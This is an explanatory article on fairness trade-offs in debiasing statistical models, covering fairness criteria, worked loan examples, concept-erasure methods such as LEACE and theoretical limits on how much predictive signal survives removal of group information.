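# Fairness trade-offs in removing bias from models: when correction discards real information, why fairness criteria conflict, and who decides

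## What does it mean to remove bias from a model?

Bias correction, or debiasing, is any change to a statistical model, its data or the decision rule built on it that aims to reduce differences in how the model treats or describes groups of people. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use such models to predict things they cannot yet observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Much of the difficulty in correcting these models arises because the same piece of information can both reveal a person's group and help predict the outcome.

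In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, points out that the length of an applicant's credit history would be valuable to a lender but could also reveal the applicant's age, which is a prohibited basis for credit decisions in the United States. Lenders typically drop such features, which makes their models less accurate. This raises the question of what exactly they lose and whether the loss is acceptable.

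### Features, scores and proxies

Here, a model is a rule that uses recorded facts about a person (the features) to guess an outcome. The guess usually starts as a score, a number meant to estimate the probability of the outcome. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, write this probability as P(Y = 1 | V = v), the chance that outcome Y occurs for someone whose features V have the values v. A threshold then converts the score into a decision. For example, a bank might lend to everyone who scores at or above the threshold and reject the rest.

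The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a bad loan and a missed good loan were equally costly, the threshold would be 50%. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) uses an example in which a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. The expected profit on a loan with repayment probability p is then p − 6(1 − p) times what a good loan earns, so lending is profitable on average only when p is above 6/7, about 86%.

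A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which law or morality restricts discrimination. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome being predicted occurs. If 60% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan, the group's base rate of repayment is 60%.

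A model is group-blind if it does not take group membership as an input. It may still use proxies, which are other features that carry information about group membership. The standard example is the postcode. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a version in which a bank's system learns from twenty years of loans that people in one postal area often defaulted, and living in that area correlates with racial origin.

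Some proxies predict an outcome only because they correlate with group membership, while others are also predictive in their own right. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives an example of the first kind, in which a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts predict default only because both are correlated with divorce. Once the model includes marital status, their predictive power falls to zero. Credit history is presumably of the second kind, since a longer record of payments should still help a lender predict default among people of the same age. The US Federal Reserve, in the definition that Sharma discusses, uses "proxy" only for the first kind. Sharma prefers a broader sense, in which a feature has "proxy capacity" to the extent that someone could recreate group membership from it. The broader sense is more useful for asking what information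 is lost when a proxy is removed, because it includes the second kind.

Real credit data contain such features. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, studied 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and found that the credit limit and the latest bill helped to predict both default and gender. Their models for predicting gender from the other features reached an AUC of up to 0.65. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They describe reconstructing gender with "high fidelity", which is too strong for 0.65, and the higher AUCs came from models that included age and marital status.

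Many weak clues can together reveal a person's group, though. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female. One such visit is weak evidence, but a whole browsing history can make the guess fairly accurate. If the average of a normally distributed feature differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, guessing the group from that feature alone succeeds about 54% of the time. With a hundred independent features of the same kind, the guess is right 84% of the time, and with four hundred it is right 98% of the time. With data that rich, deleting the "sex" column achieves very little, because the model can learn an equivalent combination of the remaining columns.

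### Three things called bias

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally as deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, moral or legal, and the same thing can deviate from one and meet another. For example, women made up 7.8% of US aerospace engineers in the figures they cite. This is a statistical deviation from women's share of the population, but whether it is also a moral bias depends on a view about how jobs ought to be distributed and on facts about how people came to hold them.

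In the statistical sense, bias is systematic error in how data or estimates represent the world as it is. Lenders' data is prone to it because they observe repayment only for people who got a loan. Mitchell and colleagues add that records of past repayment often cover only formal banking. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, made more use of informal lending, so these records understate how reliably their members repaid. Correcting errors like these should make a model both more accurate and fairer.

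People also say "bias" when a model treats groups differently or produces different results for them, even if it makes no statistical error. Suppose a bank has perfectly accurate income data from a society that systematically pays women less. The data contain no statistical bias, yet a model trained on them will carry the pay gap into its lending. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias. Correcting it can make the model describe the present less accurately. Danks and London describe the dilemma as a forced choice. When the law forbids using an informative variable, a model is biased by the legal standard if it uses the variable and by the statistical standard if it doesn't.

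The third use of "bias" concerns what a system writes or draws. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) separate distributive issues, which are about who gets loans, jobs and other goods, from representational ones, which are about how systems portray people and what social standing the portrayal gives them. An insult generated by a chatbot is a representational issue even if it doesn't affect whether anyone gets a loan. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) sort the representational harms of language systems into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure.

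Stereotyped output can also be factually wrong. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini, in June 2024) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience, although US census data show no systematic age gap between men and women at work. Here a correction would bring the output closer to the facts, but that is not always so. Engelmann and Susser argue that an accurate depiction of a group can also harm it, and that many groups have no stable reference for checking accuracy.

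This third kind of bias is awkward to measure. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI (2026) put about 45,000 prompts to seven language models and counted how often the answers matched a stereotype, with 50% meaning no preference. GPT-5.4-mini gave the stereotyped answer to every prompt it answered about who should get authority or resources, but in only 57% of sentence completions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it in 16% of answers about which of two scenarios was more plausible. The paper's main claim is that models resist stereotypes when the test is obvious and reproduce them when it is disguised. The results fit this claim poorly, since the questions about authority were among the most obvious tests and drew stereotyped answers 98% of the time on average. But they do show that the same model can look biased or unbiased depending on the form of the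 question.

### Two groups of loan applicants

Bias is easier to define in decisions than in portrayals, and a small invented example is enough to define the main fairness criteria for decisions. A bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay, and in group B, 400 would. The bank uses a single test and lends to everyone who passes. In both groups, 80% of the applicants who would repay pass the test, as do 20% of those who would not.

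| | A: would repay | A: would not repay | B: would repay | B: would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, get the loan | 480 | 80 | 320 | 120 |
| Fail, get no loan | 120 | 320 | 80 | 480 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

The bottom row shows what rejected applicants would have done, which no real bank knows. The example also assumes that the outcome is recorded without error. Under those assumptions, four rates describe how the test works in each group.

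| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | share of all applicants who pass | 560/1,000 = 56% | 440/1,000 = 44% |
| True-positive rate | share of repayers who pass | 480/600 = 80% | 320/400 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | share of non-repayers who pass | 80/400 = 20% | 120/600 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | share of those who pass who would repay | 480/560 = 85.7% | 320/440 = 72.7% |

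"Positive" here means passing the test and getting the loan. Models of default often label default as the positive outcome, which reverses the meaning of true and false positives, and *Classification* names this as a frequent source of confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains the false-positive rate as the share of positive predictions that are mistaken, but that is the false discovery rate. In the example, the false discovery rate is 14.3% for A and 27.3% for B, whereas the false-positive rate is 20% for both.

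The test's predictive signal, measured as its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, is 60 percentage points in each group. A test that passed people at random would score zero.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to essentially three. In a lending example, D = 1 means the applicant gets the loan, Y = 1 means the applicant repays it, and G is the applicant's group.

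Independence, or demographic parity, requires the same selection rate in every group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

The bank's test fails independence because the two groups' rates are 56% and 44%. The ratio of the two rates is 79%, just below the 80% threshold that some writers connect with US disparate-impact law, which covers neutral practices that burden one group without adequate justification. Independence does not depend on who would repay, so a bank could meet it by choosing borrowers carefully from group A and at random from group B.

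Separation, or equalized odds, compares people who have the same true outcome. It requires

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

and the same equality for Y = 0, which amounts to equal true-positive and equal false-positive rates. The test meets both conditions exactly. An applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in either group, and one who would not has a 20% chance. Mitchell and colleagues associate this criterion with the viewpoint of the people whom the model judges: two applicants who would both repay can expect the same treatment.

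Sufficiency starts from the decision and looks forward to the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B),

again with a matching condition for D = 0. People who received the same decision should be equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The test fails on both counts. Of those who pass, 85.7% in A and 72.7% in B would repay; of those who fail, 27.3% in A and 14.3% in B would have done so. Mitchell and colleagues link sufficiency to the decision-maker, who knows the test result and has yet to learn the outcome. The difference can matter a good deal to a bank. If a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, this bank exactly breaks even on group A, where 480 good loans offset 80 bad ones, and loses money on group B, where the 120 bad loans cost as much as 720 good ones would earn and there are only 320.

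For scores that take many values, the usual form of sufficiency is calibration within groups, which means that in every group, 70% of the applicants given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. The two are nearly equivalent, since any score that meets sufficiency can be calibrated within groups by relabelling its values. Calibration across the whole population is a weaker property. Across both groups, 1,000 applicants pass and 800 of them would repay, so a group-blind bank could give everyone who passes a score of 80% and be calibrated overall, even though that score is too low for the passing applicants in A and too high for those in B.

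An engineer asked to remove the bias from this test therefore has to know which equality the bank wants. The test already satisfies separation, so it needs no correction by that standard. Independence would require closing the 12-point gap in selection rates by lending to more people in B, fewer in A, or both. Sufficiency would not require closing that gap, but it would require A and B to have equal repayment rates among those who pass, and equal rates among those who fail. No test can meet all three criteria while the base rates differ.

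## How do the methods take group information out?

A bank that has chosen a fairness criterion can apply it at several points. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, sort the methods into those that change the data before training, those that change the training, and those that adjust the outputs of a finished model. Most of them need each person's group label at some stage, even when the aim is a model that ignores it. The least invasive method is deleting a column from the data, and the most invasive is editing the internal numbers of a trained network. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group removes no information.

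### Deleting columns

The simplest correction is to delete the group column before training, which makes the model group-blind. Two applicants with the same remaining features then always get the same score, but proxies among those features usually still reveal the group.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much a dataset's other features reveal about group membership by training classifiers to predict the group from them. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a US census dataset on income, but only 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, so the problem varies a good deal between datasets. Chest X-rays have no sex column to delete, but a neural network identified the patient's sex from them with an AUC of 0.998.

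Models trained without the group column still learn group information. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained ordinary models without sex as an input, then fitted new classifiers, called probes, to the models' internal representations. The probes recovered sex with an AUC of 0.93 on Adult and 0.98 on chest X-rays.

An engineer can also delete the proxies, the columns that correlate strongly with the group. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls deleting only the group column "unawareness" and deleting both the group column and its proxies "suppression". Ceccon and colleagues removed the column most correlated with the group, retrained the group classifier, and repeated both steps until the classifier did no better than chance. Deleting a column also removes its information about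 the outcome, which is the problem lenders face with length of credit history.

### Keeping the residuals

Residualisation keeps every column but subtracts the part that group membership predicts. The engineer regresses each feature on the group and trains the model on the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. In symbols,

X = μ + GC + U,

where X holds the features, μ the intercepts, G each person's group membership and C the estimated effect of membership on each feature. The model gets only U. When the group is the only predictor, the predicted value is just the group's average. If credit histories average 12 years in group A and 8 years in group B, an applicant with a 10-year history enters the model as −2 in group A and as +2 in group B.

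Two applicants with identical records therefore get different inputs if they belong to different groups. The final model may have no group column, but the bank used the group to prepare its data, and it needs every new applicant's group label to prepare their data the same way.

Lenders often lack that label. Lin and Booth estimate it with a mixture model, which sorts people into clusters with similar features, and replace G with each person's probabilities of belonging to the clusters. These clusters may not match the groups that the law protects. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) also proves that a score can be independent of a person's most likely group, which is the best possible guess, and still depend on their true group.

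For example, suppose that four postcodes have 100 applicants each, of whom 90, 60, 40 and 10 belong to group A and the rest to group B. The best guess of group from postcode assigns everyone in the first two postcodes to A and everyone in the other two to B. If the bank lends to everyone in the first and third postcodes, the selection rate is 50% in both guessed groups, but in the true groups it is 65% for A and 35% for B.

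### Training against an adversary

In a third approach, a neural network learns a new version of the data, called a fair representation, from which the group should be impossible to recover. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues, and the usual way of training such networks to a 2016 paper by Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey.

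The training involves three networks. An encoder f turns a person's features x into a representation f(x). A predictor h uses the representation to predict the outcome y, and an adversary a uses it to predict the group g. Training then searches for

min over f and h, max over a: L_outcome(h(f(x)), y) − λ · L_group(a(f(x)), g).

L_outcome and L_group are losses, which are larger when predictions are worse. The engineer alternates between updating the adversary to improve its guesses and updating the encoder and predictor so that outcome predictions improve and the adversary's guesses get worse. After training, the engineer discards the adversary, and the encoder can process new applicants without their group labels.

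The weight λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the outcome loss. At λ = 0, the encoder is trained in the ordinary way, on the outcome loss alone. Suppose a piece of information would lower the outcome loss by 0.02 and the adversary's loss by 0.05. Keeping it changes the total by −0.02 + 0.05λ, so the encoder should keep it if λ is below 0.4 and discard it if λ is above 0.4.

If the method worked perfectly, the representation would have the same distribution in every group, and so would any score or decision computed from it. Parikh and colleagues point out that this satisfies the independence criterion, whether or not the engineer intended it. To aim for separation instead, the engineer has to hide the group only among people with the same true outcome.

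In practice the removal is rarely complete, because the encoder only has to defeat the particular adversary it trained against. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, add that such models are hard to train, and that a suitable classifier can still partly recover the group afterwards. Methods without an adversary can also leave group information behind. Parikh and colleagues' most effective method, which matched the groups' distributions directly, lowered the probes' AUC on chest X-rays from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.64, still above chance. They suspect that some of the benefits reported for fair representations come from this incompleteness, because partial removal mildly restrains the model.

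### Erasing a direction

Concept erasure edits a trained network's embeddings without retraining the network. An embedding is the list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that represents a text or image in the network. The standard linear method is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced.

Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear model can learn nothing about the group from an embedding exactly when the average embedding is the same in every group. ("Nothing" here means that it cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, the type that logistic regression uses.) LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

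r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

The formula subtracts the average embedding E[X] from x and multiplies by W, which "whitens" the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P then picks out the part along the directions correlated with the group. With two groups, there is only one such direction. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original x. The engineer needs group labels to estimate W and P but not to apply the formula to new people. When everyone's label is available, Belrose and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient edit gives the regression residual plus a constant, so residualisation and linear erasure are closely related.

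The direction that LEACE deletes can also carry information about the outcome. In the loan example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. Suppose each applicant's embedding has two coordinates. The first is 1 for people who would repay and −1 for those who would not. The second is 1 for group A and −1 for group B.

| | Share of group | Embedding before | First coordinate after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
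| A, would repay | 60% | (1, 1) | 0.8 |
| A, would not repay | 40% | (−1, 1) | −1.2 |
| B, would repay | 40% | (1, −1) | 1.2 |
| B, would not repay | 60% | (−1, −1) | −0.8 |

Before erasure, the average embedding is (0.2, 1) in group A and (−0.2, −1) in group B. These averages differ mostly in the second coordinate, but they also differ slightly in the first because more people repay in A. LEACE therefore sets the second coordinate to zero, lowers the first by 0.2 for everyone in A, and raises it by 0.2 for everyone in B. Both groups now average (0, 0), but people in A who would repay look riskier than people in B who would repay.

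With the values in the table, a bank could still separate repayers from non-repayers perfectly, but real embeddings are noisier. If the first coordinate varies around these values with a standard deviation of 1, it ranks a random repayer above a random non-repayer 92.1% of the time before erasure and 90.9% afterwards. The drop comes from pairs with a repayer in A and a non-repayer in B, where the figure falls from 92% to 87%. It rises from 92% to 96% when the groups are reversed, but there are fewer such pairs.

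He, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this pattern in general in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the group averages separately within each outcome. In the example, it keeps the first coordinate and removes only what the second adds to it. Group can still be partly predicted, but only to the extent that repayment predicts it. This is the linear counterpart of separation, whereas LEACE is closer to independence. Another variant, SPLINCE, preserves the embedding's covariance with the outcome, but He and colleagues note that with two groups it leads to the same predictions as LEACE after an unregularised linear model is refitted to the edited embeddings.

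### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups with equal averages can still be told apart. In the last column of the table, the values 0.8 and −1.2 occur only in group A, and 1.2 and −0.8 only in group B. A logistic regression fitted to that column would give every applicant a 50% chance of belonging to A, but a model that can apply several cut-offs, such as a decision tree or a neural network, would identify everyone's group without error.

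Even a linear model can find traces of group information if it also has the outcome. For example, among people who would repay, group A is at 0.8 and group B is at 1.2, so a model can still tell them apart. Researchers found the same thing in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. The two are closely linked, since 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

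One early response was to compute many non-linear functions of the embedding and then linearly erase group information from their outputs. Akbari and colleagues explain that this protects against linear models that use those functions, but a model that combines the functions non-linearly may still recover the group.

Obliviator uses a broader measure of dependence than covariance, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance measures whether the embedding rises or falls with group membership. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between a very large family of smooth functions of the embedding and functions of the group label, and with a suitable family it is zero only if the embedding and the label are independent. Obliviator trains a series of small encoders to lower the HSIC between their output and the group label while keeping it high between their output and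 the original embedding and, in the supervised version, the task labels. Between encoders, it realigns the data so that useful information stands out more. On embeddings from a fine-tuned BERT language model, group membership could still be predicted 12 to 14 percentage points better than chance after the best earlier methods were applied, but only about as well as chance after Obliviator.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replace this procedure with a single network trained on a two-part loss:

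‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c).

Here e(x) is the erased embedding, c is the group label and d is a decoder that reconstructs the original embedding from both. The decoder receives the label separately, so the erased embedding doesn't need to contain it. The first term penalises the loss of any other information, and the second penalises any remaining dependence on the group.

### The DIAL-SENTIMENT results

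Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on DIAL-SENTIMENT, a set of tweets that a classifier labels as happy or sad. About 54.6% of the tweets are happy, so a classifier that always answers "happy" is right that often. The erased concept was race, although the race labels are based on whether a tweet is in African-American or Standard American English, not on how the writers identified themselves.

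The comparison holds fairness fixed at a level where the share of tweets classified as happy differs between the two groups by about 3 percentage points. All three results use BERT embeddings, and the accuracies are approximate.

| Method | Uses sentiment labels during erasure | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Obliviator, unsupervised | No | about 60% |
| Obliviator, supervised | Yes | about 67% |
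| Simai and colleagues | No | about 69% |

The nine-point lead over the unsupervised version of Obliviator is substantial, given that 54.6% accuracy is possible with no information at all. The lead over the supervised version is only about two points, and I would not read much into it because each method's result is the best of five training runs. The figures let us rank the methods, but we would also need the accuracy before erasure to measure how much was lost in total.

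Very little information about race remained. Three kinds of probe scored within one percentage point of 63.1%, the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. A more sensitive statistical test found no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but found some in 10 of 20 samples of 5,000.

The theory behind the method assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group, which isn't true of repayment in the loan example. Simai and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using synthetic data with three hidden quantities, one of them related to the concept being erased. Erasure still worked and the two unrelated quantities survived almost intact, but the related one became harder to recover as the relationship grew stronger. A better eraser can avoid unnecessary damage, but it can't keep information that is evidence of the group.

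### Separate thresholds

The last method changes only the decision rule and leaves the data, the training and the score alone. Parikh and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro. Suppose the bank in the loan example uses the noisy first coordinate, before any erasure, as its score and lends to everyone above zero. It then selects 57% of group A and 43% of group B. Raising the threshold to about 0.28 for A and lowering it to about −0.28 for B brings both selection rates to 50%. This changes the true-positive rate from 84% in both groups to 77% in A and 90% in B.

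This requirement is weaker than the one a fair representation imposes because, as Parikh and colleagues note, equal selection rates at one threshold don't require the whole distribution of scores to match. The bank also keeps its original score, so it can see what it loses with each change of threshold and reverse the change later. But it must know every applicant's group when it decides, and openly apply different thresholds to different groups.

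Erasing group information can have much the same effect as setting a different threshold for each group. LEACE lowered the first coordinate by 0.2 for everyone in A and raised it by 0.2 for everyone in B. Lending to everyone above zero after that edit selects the same people as using the unedited score with a threshold of 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. The selection rates still differ, at 52% and 48%, because LEACE equalises averages, not selection rates. Parikh and colleagues make the related point that if a disease presents differently in two groups, forcing their representations to match can mean treating similar patients differently because of their group.

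## When does removing group information destroy useful signal?

A bank can delete the group label from its data, or go further and alter the remaining features until the group can't be inferred from them. Deleting the label removes only the information about the outcome that the other features don't contain. Altering the features can also remove information they contain about the outcome, and how much is lost depends on the exact condition the altered features must meet.

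### Deleting the label

Let X stand for everything the bank records about an applicant except group membership. Deleting the group label loses no information about repayment exactly when repayment is independent of group given X, meaning that applicants with the same X are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to.

Removing the group label can leave a model's predictions just as accurate for two very different reasons. The remaining features may account for the whole difference between the groups. For example, if group B repays less often only because its members have lower incomes, and the bank records income, the label doesn't improve the prediction. Or the features may reveal the group so completely, as a long browsing history might, that deleting the label removes no information.

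Information theory puts a number on the loss. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y. It follows the rule

I(Y; X, G) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; G | X),

where the last term is what the group label G adds for someone who already knows X. In the loan example, half of the 2,000 applicants would repay, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each of them. The test result removes 0.278 bits of it, and the test result and group together remove 0.297. Deleting the label therefore loses 0.019 bits, or about 6% of what the bank could know.

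### What the lost information is worth

Information helps a bank only if it changes a decision. Without the group label, everyone who passes the test has an 80% chance of repaying and everyone who fails has a 20% chance. With the label, the chance for those who pass is 85.7% in group A and 72.7% in group B. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs c, the bank should lend when the chance of repayment is above c/(1 + c).

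| Cost of a default | Break-even chance | Group-blind lender | Informed lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | lends to all who pass, earns 600 | same loans, earns 600 |
| 3 | 75% | lends to all who pass, earns 200 | lends to those who pass in A, earns 240 |
| 5 | 83.3% | lends to nobody, earns 0 | lends to those who pass in A, earns 80 |

When a default costs 1, knowing the group doesn't change the lender's decisions. When it costs 3, loans to B would earn 320 and lose 360, so a lender that knows the group refuses everyone in B. This raises its profit by 40 but denies loans to 320 people who passed the test and would have repaid.

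If a default costs 5 instead, the group-blind lender refuses everyone, because an 80% chance of repayment is too low. Deleting the label therefore denies loans to 480 good borrowers in A and doesn't help anyone in B.

For people who pass, the label matters only if the break-even chance lies between 72.7% and 85.7%. For people who fail, the range is 14.3% to 27.3%. Because this test has only two results, deleting the label changes the decision for either everyone in a group who got the same result or none of them. With a finer score, some applicants would be close to any threshold, so deleting the label would nearly always change a few decisions. Those changes would usually cost the bank little, since loans near the threshold roughly break even.

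### Why scrubbing conflicts with prediction

Scrubbing is harder because the outcome itself carries information about the group. He and colleagues calculate how well the outcome alone predicts the group. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the AUC is 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.6. Even a score that predicted repayment perfectly and contained no other information would therefore reveal something about group membership.

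Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive exactly how the two are linked. (The title refers to a separate theorem on checklists of fairness criteria.) Let s be a group's selection rate, p its base rate, and TPR and FPR its true-positive and false-positive rates. The people selected are either repayers or non-repayers, so in each group

s = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A and rearranging gives

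s_A − s_B = p_A (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B).

The first two terms on the right are differences between the groups among people with the same outcome, and separation requires both to be zero. The last term is the base-rate gap times the predictive signal. The bank's original test satisfies separation, so only the last term remains, and the gap in selection rates is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The whole gap comes from predicting repayment equally well in two groups that repay at different rates.

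The identity also applies to scrubbed features. Take any yes-or-no question about them, such as whether the third number is above 2, and treat "yes" as the decision. If the features satisfy independence, the left side is zero. If they also satisfy separation, the first two terms on the right are zero. This leaves

(p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B) = 0.

When the base rates differ, the second factor must be zero, so repayers and non-repayers in B are equally likely to get a "yes". By separation, the same is true in A. This holds for every question about the features, so the features have the same distribution among repayers and non-repayers, and no model built on them can distinguish the two. Matsui Smola and Smola prove this with kernel mean embeddings, which represent a whole distribution as a single vector, but the arithmetic above is enough.

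The abstract of Matsui Smola and Smola's paper overstates the result. According to the abstract, features that remove group information also remove all predictive signal, but the theorem applies only to features that satisfy both independence and separation. Matsui Smola and Smola argue that features need both for every model built on them to be fair. A bank that wants only one can keep a good deal of signal.

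### How much signal a given gap allows

The same identity gives a limit for features or decisions that meet the criteria only approximately. In each group,

signal ≤ (independence gap + separation gap) / base-rate gap.

For a yes-or-no decision, the independence gap is the difference in selection rates, and the separation gap is the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. The base-rate gap in the loan example is 0.2.

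| Lending rule | Independence gap | Separation gap | Signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to all who pass | 0.12 | 0 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Lend to exactly 500 in each group | 0 | 0.107 | 0.536 | 75.7% |
| Refuse a random half, apply the test to the rest | 0.06 | 0 | 0.3 | 65% |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

All four rules reach the limit exactly. Under the second rule, the bank starts with the best prospects and breaks ties at random. In A it lends to 500 of the 560 people who pass, and in B to all 440 who pass and 60 of those who fail. The true-positive rate becomes 71.4% in A and 82.1% in B, and the false-positive rate becomes 17.9% in A and 28.6% in B. The rule meets independence and still keeps 89% of the original signal.

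Reducing the selection gap while keeping separation is much more expensive. The third rule is the construction Matsui Smola and Smola use to show that the limit is attainable: replacing a random share of decisions with a constant shrinks the selection gap and the signal by the same factor. They also prove that any decision satisfying separation has

error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection gap / base-rate gap),

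where p is the base rate in the whole population, here 50%. Halving the bank's selection gap in this way raises the error from 20% to at least 35%, and closing it completely raises the error to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. A bank willing to give up separation can close the gap for 4.3 points of accuracy.

The conflict also explains the LEACE example, in which linear erasure gave both groups the same average but left repayers at 0.8 in A and 1.2 in B. With averages in place of rates, the identity becomes 0 = 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 2. The method could equalise the overall averages only by creating a difference of 0.4 among people with the same outcome. He et al. prove that, in general, when the outcome and the group are associated, a linear eraser cannot hide the group both overall and within each outcome without removing the linear signal. They tested LEACE with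 four vision models on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In all four models, information about the erased attribute survived among people with the same outcome.

### The limit on real data

Matsui Smola and Smola compared several methods with their limit on three datasets. Two are Adult and COMPAS, the income and criminal-justice datasets already described. The third consists of 195,665 Californians from the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS), with income as the outcome and white and non-white respondents as the groups.

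They first trained three kinds of fair representation at a range of fairness weights and fitted a simple classifier to each. Every result lay below the limit, but as they point out, the algebra guarantees this, so it isn't evidence for the theorem. Most results lay well below the limit, which is more informative because it means the classifiers had less signal than their remaining group gaps would have allowed.

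They then kept the original features and searched directly for the best decision rule, with a separate, partly random threshold for each group. The last column below is the base-rate gap multiplied by the signal, which equals the selection gap that any rule with exact separation must have.

| Dataset | Base-rate gap | Best signal in the two groups | Best signal with exact separation | Selection gap required |
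|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.199 | 0.633 and 0.730 | 0.633 | 0.126 |
| COMPAS | 0.132 | 0.306 and 0.369 | 0.306 | 0.040 |
| ACS | 0.086 | 0.636 and 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.055 |

Exact separation removed no signal from the group that was harder to predict. It reduced the other group's signal to the same level, a loss of 13% on Adult, 17% on COMPAS and 1% on ACS. On new data, the rules for Adult and ACS had 1.09 and 1.005 times the minimum unfairness possible for their signal, so they stayed close to the limit. The COMPAS rule had 1.87 times the minimum, but the test on that dataset was too weak to tell whether the rule was at the limit.

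The fair representations themselves had lost little of the original signal. At each method's best setting, the same search recovered 93% to 98% of it on Adult and nearly all of it on the other two datasets. Because the search uses the group label, this shows only that the features still contained the signal, not that they had stopped revealing the group.

### What independence alone costs

Adversarial training usually aims only for independence, so the theorem about both criteria doesn't settle what it costs. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove that features Z satisfy

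I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; G) + H(Y | G),

where H(Y | G) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the group is known. This follows because Z cannot reveal more about Y than it reveals about Y and G together. If the features reveal nothing about the group, the information they carry about the outcome is at most H(Y | G). In the loan example, this is 0.971 out of 1 bit, so the limit hardly matters there. It matters when group membership nearly determines the outcome.

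Li and colleagues created such a case with CelebA. The task was to recognise blond hair, and they removed all blond men and all non-blond women from the training photographs. An ordinary network then reached 66% accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%. Six bias-removal methods scored between 63% and 67%, and their features contained almost as much information about sex as the ordinary network's. In a second experiment, the networks had to read digits that were coloured by number during training but randomly coloured in the test. The methods helped when each digit's training colour varied moderately, but stopped helping as the colours became more consistent, and earlier papers had not tested colours that consistent.

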